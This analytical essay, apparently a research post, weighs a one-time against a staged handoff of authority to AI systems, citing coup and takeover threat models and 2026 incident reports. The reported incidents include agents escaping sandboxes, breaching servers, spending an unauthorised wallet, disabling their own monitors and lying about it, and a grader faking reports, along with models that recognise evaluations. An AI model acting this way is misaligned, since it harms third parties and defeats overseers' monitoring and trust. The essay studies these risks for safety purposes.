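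Anyone designing a group of AI systems faces a tradeoff over how similar to make them. In the driving experiment, models without special training rarely got in each other's way, while models with different training usually did. Making systems more alike should reduce miscoordination and perhaps conflict, but it makes collusion easier and shared failures more likely. A designer could require different training along with agreed rules for emergencies, but someone would have to test the systems together to see whether that worked.

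Even very different AI systems may make a deal. In the Slowdown ending, the misaligned Chinese system DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 through deniable hints. Safer-4 knows that DeepCent-2 is misaligned, but agrees to divide the resources of space because the deal is good for its American owners. The two systems design a third, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal under cover of a peace treaty. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 deceives China. A rule requiring AI systems to agree may therefore not protect everyone, because an aligned system might serve only the people it is aligned with.

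### Coups by the people in charge

A single powerful AI system also gives great power to whoever directs it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that people who seize power normally need many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems could remove this safeguard by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

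Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. Leaders might openly build AI systems loyal to them personally and use them to replace soldiers and officials. Someone inside an AI company might give its systems a secret loyalty, which the systems could pass on to the successors they help build. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, hack its opponents or design weapons. All of these are easier when one project is far ahead of the others.

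Several AI systems with different owners would make a coup harder. If one system were secretly loyal to a person or group, the others could uncover this, and they could also warn the public or help a government defend itself. Not everyone who worries about dangerous AI wants to concentrate power in response. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan, for example, calls for spreading power across more companies and countries while slowing development.

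Dividing power among people doesn't necessarily require more AI systems. In the Slowdown ending, some of the people with access to the AI dream of taking over the world. The Oversight Committee puts several people in charge of one system and makes a takeover harder by letting every member, with their staff and AI assistants, read the records of all interactions with the models. This arrangement depends on the members' willingness to oppose one another, and before the 2028 election a majority does vote to give both candidates mostly equal access to AI. But if the members always agree with the AI, they provide little protection against it.

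Many separately owned systems also mean many potential plotters. Each would be less able to take over the whole world, but a plotter could still seize a country where their system had no serious rival. A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. One commenter on the coup report argued that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily rely on other people to control those systems.

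### When one actor would be safer

The case for a single stabilizing actor is strongest if one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe before others could respond. In that case, the risk in the table is 20% for one system and 67% for five independent ones. Shared flaws narrow this difference but don't reverse it, because they make the systems more likely to be all sound or all misaligned.

If a catastrophe would require a majority of the systems to fail, one actor is safer only if rivalry between several systems adds enough danger. With independent systems, conflict and miscoordination would need about a 15% chance of causing catastrophe to cancel the benefit of mutual monitoring. With the shared flaw, a chance of less than 6% would be enough. Correlated failure therefore strengthens the case for one actor here, because it makes mutual monitoring less valuable. Any extra risk of a coup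 under a single actor would raise both figures.

The comparison also depends on whether people could make a single system more trustworthy than each of several systems. A joint project might put all the best safety researchers to work on one system and spare them the pressure of a race. If this reduced the system's chance of misalignment from 20% to 10%, it would be safer than the five systems with the shared flaw, even if a catastrophe required a majority of them. It would still be riskier than five independent systems that avoided conflict. A single project's system might also get less scrutiny, because no competitor would have a reason to look for its faults. The project would also have to prevent others from building powerful systems, or the world would still end up with several.

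A coalition could combine some of the advantages of both arrangements. It could act as one toward outsiders, with a shared right to stop dangerous projects. Its most serious actions could require approval from several differently trained AI systems and several groups of people. This would reduce members' incentives to strike each other first only if none of them could use its own system to attack the rest. The coalition could also give its systems joint authority gradually, one task at a time.

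## Whether a single handoff would end the danger

An actor powerful enough to stabilize the world might still fail to do it, but the fifth premise of the argument against gradual handoff is that a single transfer of enough authority would end the acute risk period. For the government that can hand over authority today with a step risk of 30%, this premise means the hazard rate drops to zero right after the handoff and the chance of survival stays at 70%.

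If a single handoff lowers the rate only to 1% a year, the remaining danger over the six years of a staged handoff reduces the single handoff's chance of survival to 66%. Staging is then safer in case A if its total step risk is below 11%, double the earlier limit. In case C, where staging was less safe even with perfectly safe transfers, it is now safer if its step risk is below 3.6%. If the rate drops only to 2%, the limits rise to 16% in case A and 9% in case C. Danger after the sixth year doesn't affect the comparison, as long as both plans leave the world in the same condition.

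### What the AI systems would still have to do

In Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, a company hands its AI development to AI systems while its competitors are still racing. The roadmap describes four ways these systems could then prevent anyone from creating a misaligned superintelligence.

The systems might find a cheap way to align more capable AI and share it with the competitors, who would have little reason to refuse. Many different owners would then have aligned systems. That would remove the danger of AI systems pursuing goals of their own, but an aligned system may still do whatever its owner wants. Terrorists and aggressive governments would remain dangerous, so the acute risk period might not be over.

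If aligning AI continues to take a lot of time and resources, competitors in a hurry won't do it, and Greenblatt and Larsen think they will very likely lose control of their systems. The company's own systems could try to stay ahead of everyone else, but safety work would slow them down, and a competitor that skips it might overtake them. They might also have to stay ahead in more than one technology, since rapid progress in software could lead to rapid progress in nanotechnology. Staying ahead would give the systems time to become strong enough to end the danger, but it wouldn't end the danger by itself.

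Third, governments could ban the competitors from building powerful AI or require everyone to use the expensive alignment method. Finally, the AI systems could stop competitors by force or sabotage, which in the extreme case means the company takes over the world. This wouldn't require anyone's agreement, but competitors who expect it have more reason to race, as Critch warned.

Most of these outcomes depend on what competitors and governments do, so a fast transfer wouldn't necessarily end the danger quickly. A company could hand over everything in one afternoon, and the danger could still last another two years until governments agree on a treaty.

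### The 90% estimate and its conditions

In their essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Stastny put a question mark after their estimate of a better than 90% chance with about a month's lead, and attached several conditions. They assume the systems aren't scheming, although they think avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty. They also assume that nothing else, such as outsiders tampering with the training data or systems behaving differently because they recognize a test, has made the safety tests misleading. Finally, the systems must start out aligned, wise and competent enough to make each later generation better than themselves in all these respects. They call this starting condition a "Basin of Good Deference". They are fairly confident something like it exists, but think it may be very hard to reach.

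If a company has a 75% chance of meeting the conditions and a 90% chance of success once it has met them, and failing to meet them leads to catastrophe, its overall chance of success is about 68%. If meeting them is less likely, the overall chance could easily fall below half. So Greenblatt can give such a hopeful estimate and still consider an AI takeover arguably the most likely result of following his roadmap.

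The starting condition matters so much because the handoff by humans is only the first. The AI systems will build successors and hand authority to them, and the successors will do the same. If each of ten handoffs carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 40%. If the first carries 5% and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 10%. A handoff that looks like a single step to the people making it may therefore involve many steps that they can no longer supervise.

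A month's lead might be enough because AI systems about as capable as top human experts could work more than 30 times as fast as people. Each could do about two and a half years of thinking in a month. They could also gain time by making deals with competitors or hindering them. But nobody knows how much extra work it takes to keep each generation trustworthy. Greenblatt and Stastny think it could be negligible, or ten times the work of making the systems more capable. If it is ten times, only one eleventh of the effort would go into capabilities, and a month's lead would probably not last long.

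Some of that work lies in fields where people can hardly check the results. In the online discussion *ai 2040 plan a*, a member of the team behind the *AI 2040* scenario agrees that making AI systems competent enough at philosophy may be very difficult. The scenario's main solution is for many people to spend years working with systems of roughly human ability, but a company with a lead of a few months can't wait that long.

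A staged handoff, like a single one, ends with AI systems in charge, and they would face the same tasks. Their chance of failing matters to the choice between the plans only if one plan makes failure more likely than the other. Staging would make failure more likely if it used up the lead, and less likely if it gave the systems a better start.

### Why a weak system would not be enough

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that no AI system is both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough to stop every other project. An AI that improved public debate online would be fairly safe, but it wouldn't prevent a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later. An AI that could disable the world's advanced AI chips would prevent that. Yudkowsky didn't recommend this, and used the example only to show roughly how much power stopping other projects requires. A system with that much power could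 also do enormous harm. He compared such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its builders actively keep it safe.

This raises the step risk of the decisive option. A staged handoff can begin with a system whose failure people would survive, but a one-time handoff has to begin with one whose failure they might not survive. Tests on weaker systems provide limited evidence about a stronger one, because it has options they never had, including a takeover that would succeed. Some faults, such as behaving well to deceive operators, may also appear only once a system is capable enough. Yudkowsky thought that having only one try would be extremely dangerous even with unlimited time, and that a deadline would be extremely dangerous even with unlimited tries. AI developers face both the single try, which corresponds to step risk, and the deadline, which corresponds to the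 state risk of waiting.

His argument therefore supports both sides. If no weak system can remove the danger, then the early stages of a handoff can't remove it either, which is close to the third premise. But the argument also makes a step risk of 30% look optimistic. Yudkowsky said he would accept a plan with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thought existing methods were nowhere near that. If the single transfer had a step risk of 50%, staging would be safer with a total step risk of up to 33% in case A, and up to 27% even in case C. Staging also ends with a transfer to a very powerful system, so the earlier stages help only if what people learn from weaker systems still applies to that one.

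The argument is most convincing when an AI has to stop every other project by itself. Governments can already close datacenters and restrict chip sales. A limited AI could add to their power by helping them verify a treaty, without being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky doubts that governments would act. He may be right, but that doubt is about politics, not about how dangerous a useful AI must be.

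### Pressure inside the group that holds power

In MIRI's plan, if the transfer succeeds and the AI systems stop every competing project, a calm period follows in which people can make the long-run choices without hurrying. In an online discussion of pivotal acts, one writer objected that this period might be short because pressure can also come from inside the group that holds power.

In the writer's example, the UN Security Council authorizes a man named Dave to launch an AI that permanently shuts down all unauthorized projects. The AI also ensures that any later system pursues exactly the goal its designers give it. Without Dave's AI, some other AI would almost certainly have killed everyone. But internal pressure forces the world to launch a far more powerful AI soon afterwards, and a global electorate has to choose its goal quickly.

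All but one of the proposed goals would turn out well. The exception is maximizing the sum of everyone's preferences, rescaled so that each person's vary by the same amount. Nobody has noticed that an AI with this goal would build a successor that tries to reduce both suffering and the number of people. Life would be very pleasant, nobody would feel pressured, and humanity would die out over a few dozen generations. Whether humanity dies out this way depends on whether someone spots the flaw before the vote.

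The example is contrived and doesn't explain the internal pressure it assumes. In practice, it might come from members who are old or ill and want medicines a stronger AI could provide, or from a faction that expects to lose its majority. Before the handoff, members could agree on a minimum waiting period and on who may shorten it, but they would also need a way to enforce that agreement on themselves.

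A critic replied that an act isn't pivotal unless it provides ample time. Another commenter pointed out that Arbital's definition also covers events that greatly improve humanity's chances without settling the outcome. Arbital's example is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the scans at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives the researchers time to work on alignment but doesn't guarantee that they solve it. Under the critic's stricter definition, a pivotal act would always provide enough time, but people might not know beforehand whether a planned act would be pivotal.

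### Whether the risk would stay low

Even a patient stabilizing actor would have to keep the world safe for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that existential risk is unusually high now and will later fall to a very low level and stay there. In a simple model that Thorstad uses, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of catastrophe, r. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, and adding up the value of all future centuries gives:

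expected value = v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 1% it is worth 99, which is still short compared with the millions of years that many people concerned about existential risk have in mind. Thorstad considers several reasons why the risk might fall much further, including an existential risk Kuznets curve, and finds them unconvincing.

In a forum discussion of Thorstad's work, one participant gave the example of nuclear weapons, whose invention was a transition but left behind a danger that rises and falls with international politics. Advanced AI could be similar, because people would still know how to build it after a handoff. The stabilizing actor would then have to keep preventing its misuse for as long as that knowledge survived.

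Another participant replied that if no achievable way of organizing society makes the risk very low, humanity is unlikely to have a very long future whatever anyone decides now. If some way does, the important question is whether humanity has any chance of reaching it, and Thorstad's doubts that this is likely don't show that it is impossible. The first participant asked why the risk couldn't settle at about 1%, as it perhaps has with nuclear weapons. The second replied that it could, but the future would then probably not be very large. A third participant put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, so estimates differ enormously even for a danger that has existed for decades.

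A lasting risk of 1% a century hardly affects the choice between one transfer and several. It adds less than 0.1 percentage points of risk over six years, and the world would face it afterwards under either plan. Thorstad's doubts therefore mainly affect how much humanity gains by getting through the acute risk period. They would be a reason against the one-time handoff in particular only if the remaining risk were much larger, such as 1% a year.

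### Taking authority back

After what Greenblatt and Stastny call full deference, people rely on the AI systems for everything and have no other way to restrain them. If the systems turn out to be seeking power for themselves, people can't correct the mistake. People may also be unable to correct other mistakes, because by the time they notice one, the systems may already have attacked a rival's datacenters or replaced themselves with successors that no human has examined.

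The online essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) offers a more hopeful view. It suggests that AI development might slow down within a couple of weeks of humans handing both trust and decisions to AI systems. Aligned systems would be frightened by the speed of progress, as their human predecessors were, but they might be better at negotiating and at building the technology to enforce agreements. Rivals might also trust them more because they could inspect the systems' code. One commenter objected that this no longer holds, because developers now grow AI systems through training and even the systems can't interpret their own internals. The essay also acknowledges that progress might instead become wildly faster.

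The essay also suggests that AI systems might hand authority back to humans. They might conclude that the handoff was a mistake, for instance because people had exaggerated the outside dangers. They might achieve their limited goals, such as ending the acute risk period and preventing coups, and leave the larger questions to people. They might need to become more capable to go further, but find that they couldn't make themselves trustworthy at that level. Or they might discover that they were misaligned but be honest enough to say so.

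In each of these cases, the AI systems decide whether to return authority. The possibility of getting it back would help if people had handed over sooner than they needed to, since loyal systems could tell them so. But few disloyal systems would volunteer to give up power, so it offers little protection against handing authority to such systems, which is the error that contributes most to the step risk.

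The essay concludes that people shouldn't dismantle their decision-making institutions during a handoff. A commenter replied that keeping the institutions isn't enough, because the people in them could lose the ability to do the work. After a handoff, humans would mostly answer questions and review proposals. People learn to judge such work by devising options, choosing under pressure and carrying out decisions, and they would get little practice at any of these. They would also hand over the hardest decisions first, and these teach the most. Their reviews might still sound competent long after they had lost the skill, and the better the AI systems performed, the less reason anyone would have to pay to maintain it.

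Suppose a tenth of a ministry's experienced officials leave each year, and their replacements only review proposals from AI systems. After ten years, only about 35% of the officials would have made decisions without those proposals. If the AI systems then handed back authority, the officials might not be able to use it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, has a broader worry that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

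People's skills can also fade during a staged handoff, and a long one gives them more time to fade. But people can practice on the decisions they still control. They could also regularly make some of the decisions that AI systems had taken over, as airline pilots practice flying by hand.

### Who has the right to decide

Nate Soares of MIRI argues that a small group may have to act for everyone. He agrees that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but he doesn't see one, and he doubts that a committee would do well. In his view, whoever happens to be in a position to prevent a catastrophe has to do it, but they must not then decide how the future goes. They should leave that to some process that lets humanity's values develop. Soares thinks it would be a tragedy if any modern society fixed its morals in place for all later generations, just as it would have been if the Romans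 had done so.

Soares expects such a group to show restraint partly because the alignment researchers he knows already want to avoid imposing their own values. He also thinks anyone able to end the danger without killing everyone would have to be unusually competent and sane. These reasons were reasonable when applied to a small community of researchers, but they are weak evidence about the large companies and governments that would carry out a handoff today. Outsiders would also have no way to hold the group to its promise once it had the power to stop everyone else.

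Not everyone who favors a handoff wants to leave the future so open. The Forethought essay favors morally reflective AI systems partly because they would improve the odds of a nearly ideal world. It responds to the worry that this takes decisions away from humans by arguing that the path without a handoff would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. One commenter on Soares's defense objected that a future free to develop its own values is also free to permit torture, so even a group that tries to leave every option open is making a moral choice.

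The question became a public dispute in November 2026. Citing people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some of the company's employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if it can do so safely. She also quoted Amodei's past remarks, including one that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

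Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. As Castro reports, he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by Mills's report. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rival executives of using phrases about human control to position themselves commercially and politically while building much the same products. On November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

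Amodei's distinction doesn't settle whether AI systems should stabilize the world. A system that stopped dangerous AI projects would decide what other people may build and enforce those decisions, which is a large part of governing, even though stopping such projects looks like a task with a clear purpose. Amodei also said that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, but a quick handoff would require people to give up some self-determination for security. Democratic approval of the handoff might not protect self-determination much, because in a decision handoff, as *Types of Handoff to AIs* defines it, people may keep the right to object and simply stop using it.

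These public statements are weak evidence of what companies would do under pressure. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover. In a lecture later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball urged his audience to reject this expectation. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo almost exactly that, as she recounts in *Handing over humanity* (2026). If leaders promise never to hand over authority while many of their staff expect it to happen anyway, companies seem more likely to drift into a handoff than to plan one.

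Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, makes the more basic objection that nobody voted for the attempt to replace people with machines, or would if given the chance. This applies to both staged and one-time handoffs. It also matters for safety, because people who consider a transfer illegitimate may resist it, attack the AI systems or secretly build their own, which would keep the hazard rate above zero after the transfer. A treaty approved by many legislatures would be much less likely to provoke this than a decision by one company. The public would have only one chance to refuse a one-time handoff, or none if a company acts in secret, whereas a staged handoff gives them several chances for as long as they can still take the authority back.

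## What can be learned by handing over authority in stages

A staged handoff gives the public several chances to refuse, and it also gives the people in charge several chances to find out what their AI systems are like. For example, a government might let an AI system repair one ministry's software for six months while officials record what it does, including anything it had no permission to do. The officials would respond to any faults by retraining the system or tightening its permissions. They would then decide whether to let it maintain the software of ten ministries. If the results were bad, they would give it less additional authority or none.

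### Making a system safer and finding out whether it is safe

Officials make the system safer when they find a fault and repair it, but a stage that passes without trouble changes only people's confidence in the system.

Suppose there is a chance μ that the system is disloyal, and a chance s that a disloyal system would give itself away during a stage. After a stage without incident, the chance that the system is disloyal becomes:

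new μ = μ × (1 − s) / (μ × (1 − s) + 1 − μ)

If μ is 30% and s is 50%, the chance of disloyalty falls to 18% after one clean stage, 10% after two and 5% after three. If s is only 10%, the chance is still 24% after three clean stages.

This knowledge protects people only if they would act on a bad result. With s at 50%, a government that stops whenever a stage reveals disloyalty has less than a 4% chance of ending up with a disloyal system in full control, compared with 30% for a government that carries on regardless. In case A, staging had to bring the total step risk below 5.5% to beat the single transfer. A government that stops would achieve this, provided that the early stages did little harm and it could replace a rejected system quickly.

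According to Redwood Research's essay on deference, people may be able to improve a system without being able to tell when it is good enough, which could lead both humans and AI systems to put their effort in the wrong places. Developers who train a system until a fault stops appearing may also be unable to tell whether they removed the fault or taught the system to hide it, because in either case the fault might not appear in the next stage.

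### Two economic models of learning about harm

Economists have studied the similar problem of how fast to adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, the damage grows with its capability, and some sectors that adopted it can't switch back.

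Acemoglu and Lensman assume that any harm becomes apparent at a fixed rate, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. In the formula above, s then depends only on how much time passes. Waiting reveals as much as using the technology does, and does less damage if the technology turns out to be harmful. The best policy is therefore to begin with the sectors where the potential damage is smallest, wait, and speed up adoption once a disaster looks unlikely.

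In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful at the start, and if it is harmful, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's quality grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because it could do more damage by the time anyone discovers the harm.

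Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. In his model, harm shows up only when people use AI, and the chance of seeing it equals the share of possible uses they adopt. There are two periods. Full use brings a benefit b in each period and, if the AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The weight δ says how much the second period counts. If people can reverse their decision, full use in the first period is worthwhile when:

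b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

The first two terms give the expected result of the first period. The last term is the value of continuing, which people do only if no harm has appeared. This value can justify using an AI that people expect to do more harm than good at first, because otherwise they would never find out whether it is harmful.

Gans also considers "lab learning", the case Acemoglu and Lensman assume, in which tests reveal harm without any real-world use. The table shows the share of possible uses that people should adopt in the first period under his model, using made-up values: b = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.9, and a 50% chance that tests find a real harm.

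| Chance that the AI is harmful | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Learning from tests, reversible | Learning from tests, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 28% | 100% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 28%, full use would do more harm than good on average in the first period. People should still adopt the AI fully if they can learn only from use and can undo the decision, but they should adopt less than half if they can't undo it. If tests would teach them enough, they should wait. The two models therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest. When Gans assumes irreversible adoption and learning from tests, he also favors caution. Acemoglu and Lensman say that learning from early use could justify experiments in a few sectors, but they leave that possibility to later work.

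A staged handoff looks most like the case in the second column of the table, since people learn partly from use and can take back authority more easily early on than later. In a newspaper essay, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommended a similar approach, using small experiments to reveal harms while people can still limit the damage.

Both models leave out much of what makes a handoff dangerous. In each of them, society survives the disaster, so someone is always left to learn from it. People who wait only forgo benefits, since no rival or terrorist threatens them in the meantime. Both models also assume that the harm isn't concealed. A disloyal AI system could choose when to reveal itself, so s would depend on its plans as well as on how long or how widely people use it.

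### Which lessons need real authority

People can do all their testing before either kind of handoff, so what they learn from tests gives staging no advantage over a single transfer. Staging has an advantage only where people can't learn what they need to know without granting some authority.

Gans thinks tests work well when conditions in the laboratory resemble those outside, as they often do for medicines and building materials. They work less well when people change their behavior in response to what is being tested. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but have broad effects once everyone uses it. In a handoff, tests could show whether a system can break into a network, or whether it cheats when a task is impossible. They would reveal little about whether ministers stop reading the system's proposals after a year of good ones, or whether a rival state accepts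 its reports on a treaty.

According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, some behaviors appear only after long use, and short tests may miss how a model handles long-term goals, repeated interactions or conflicting instructions.

A ministry could learn some of this without handing over any authority. For a year, it could have an AI system write a decision on every case its officials decide, without carrying out any of the system's decisions. Officials would learn a good deal about the system's judgment at almost no risk. But they wouldn't learn how it behaves once it can act, and would learn little about decisions whose results take decades to appear.

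### What agents did in 2026

Much of what developers learned about misbehaving AI agents in 2026 came from training and testing, before anyone had deliberately given those agents authority. The best-documented case is the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in supposedly isolated environments used an internal service for downloading software as a message board and as a route to the internet.

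In July, agents working on a set of 898 hacking tasks began looking for the answers on outside services, and some broke into Hugging Face's servers. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. The agents divided the work and called themselves a swarm. One of them reasoned that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

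Learning this way did less harm than learning the same thing from agents in charge of a country's networks would have. The result also depended heavily on the test conditions. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards that its customers' systems have. When it later repeated the hacking tasks with the instructions and software that surround its public models, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A test without safeguards may therefore overstate how dangerous a system would be in use, though it reveals more about what the system would do if the safeguards failed.

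By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning includes repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers hadn't given it, after deciding that the owner had effectively abandoned the money.

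The breach of an Australian Medicare portal shows how long such a lesson can take to reach a government. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into the portal on June 19. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. On September 10 it emailed the agency's address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message until the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on September 19, three months after it happened. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the delay, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

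If a stage lasts two years, a three-month delay in learning of a breach does little harm. But a developer in a close race might have to shorten its stages to two months each to preserve its lead time, and it would then probably grant the AI more authority before it learned of the breach.

Two cases from early October come closer to a real handoff, because the agents were doing ordinary programming work for OpenAI's staff. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), a GPT-6.1 Sol agent switched off security alerts on October 3 while fixing a testing system. Someone had told it not to send messages on the company's chat service. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it hadn't. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring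 System* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't count these cases among its most severe.

OpenAI couldn't tell whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might be enough to fix the first problem, and the company could then reasonably give the agents more work. But giving more authority to agents that tend to evade monitoring would be a serious mistake. People can therefore learn exactly what a system did during a stage and still not know whether to give it more authority.

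### What changed as a result

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company moved staff to security and alignment work, built more isolated test environments, and began training models to stop or ask for help when a task looks impossible. It is also training them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

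OpenAI also changed how it monitors its models' written reasoning. It had monitors for this before July but didn't run them on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It now requires monitoring in training and tests whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When the system raises one of the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

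These repairs probably made OpenAI's systems safer. It is harder to say how safe the systems are now, and the two October cases suggest that problems remain. OpenAI did disclose those cases faster than earlier ones, making both public within 17 days.

The published record is also incomplete. In September OpenAI admitted that it had withheld a case in which agents took over a German programming wiki, because the case resembled others it had already shared. Outside researchers had traced more than 15,000 edits to the agents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI then introduced a process for reporting such cases, but Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws wouldn't have required the company to report them. METR warns in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database that relies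 mostly on public reports, that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

A longer list of incidents can mean that agents are behaving worse, that developers are looking harder, or that developers are more willing to publish what they find. Anyone deciding whether to hand over more authority would need to know which of these is true, as well as how many runs developers checked and how many faults they found.

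### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors could make it harder for a developer to overlook or withhold evidence from a stage of the handoff. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach independently and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. Since then, both leading American developers have agreed to more lasting arrangements.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees much the same access as its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential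 information and ask them to delay publication.

Assessors of this kind would be most useful just before each new grant of authority, when a developer has the strongest reason to read its own results generously. They could also tell governments about a breach before the developer does, if their agreements allow that. But METR is a nonprofit and can't order a developer to stop, as a bank examiner's agency can with a bank, so a developer could read a damning report and make the grant anyway.

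Access also creates a new target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but attackers would have reason to put much more effort into targeting an assessor with an employee's access to the strongest models.

### Systems that know they are being tested

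In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested, or that it behaved better as a result. But a disloyal system that recognized a test would have a strong reason to pass it.

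The remaining 4% may still be useful. In about 40 of every 1,000 tests, the model wouldn't consider that it might be in an evaluation, and a careless schemer might reveal itself in one of those. A more careful one might treat every unfamiliar situation as a possible test. Investigators also have less evidence to work with than they used to. According to Fortune, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about potential misbehavior.

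Giving a system real authority may not get around this problem, even though its work then has consequences outside a laboratory. Every stage of a staged handoff is openly a test, and the reward for passing is more authority. A disloyal system therefore doesn't need to work out whether anyone is watching, and s might be close to zero until the last transfer.

Even a system that isn't pretending might behave differently once it had enough power to take over. *What if AI is developed only slowly*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that slow integration would very likely still end in catastrophe, because power would keep passing to AI systems until some group of them could take the planet's resources for themselves. People's future would then depend on whether anything in that group cared about them.

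The page is right that going slowly doesn't remove this final step, but the earlier steps can still expose carelessness, poor judgment and cheating, which a system has less reason or ability to hide than a plan to take over. They can also show which training methods produce these faults. Someone who mainly fears that an AI will hide such a plan until it can succeed should therefore expect much less from a staged handoff than someone who mainly fears incompetence.

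### People who miss or ignore the results

The value of s also depends on the reviewers, whose skills may fade as the handoff goes on. Suppose the chance of catching a disloyal system is 50% in the first stage, 25% in the second and 12.5% in the third. Three clean stages would lower the chance of disloyalty from 30% to 12%, compared with 5% if the chance of catching it stayed at 50%. The people in charge might not notice the difference, because the record would look the same in both cases.

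Developers already leave much of the reviewing to AI. Forlini reports that in the hospital data case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect but did not consistently flag the break-in. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that such a grader can make matters worse, because a model rewarded for cheating will probably cheat more. In the latest of the 19 cases, on October 6, the misbehaving model was itself a grader and tried to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

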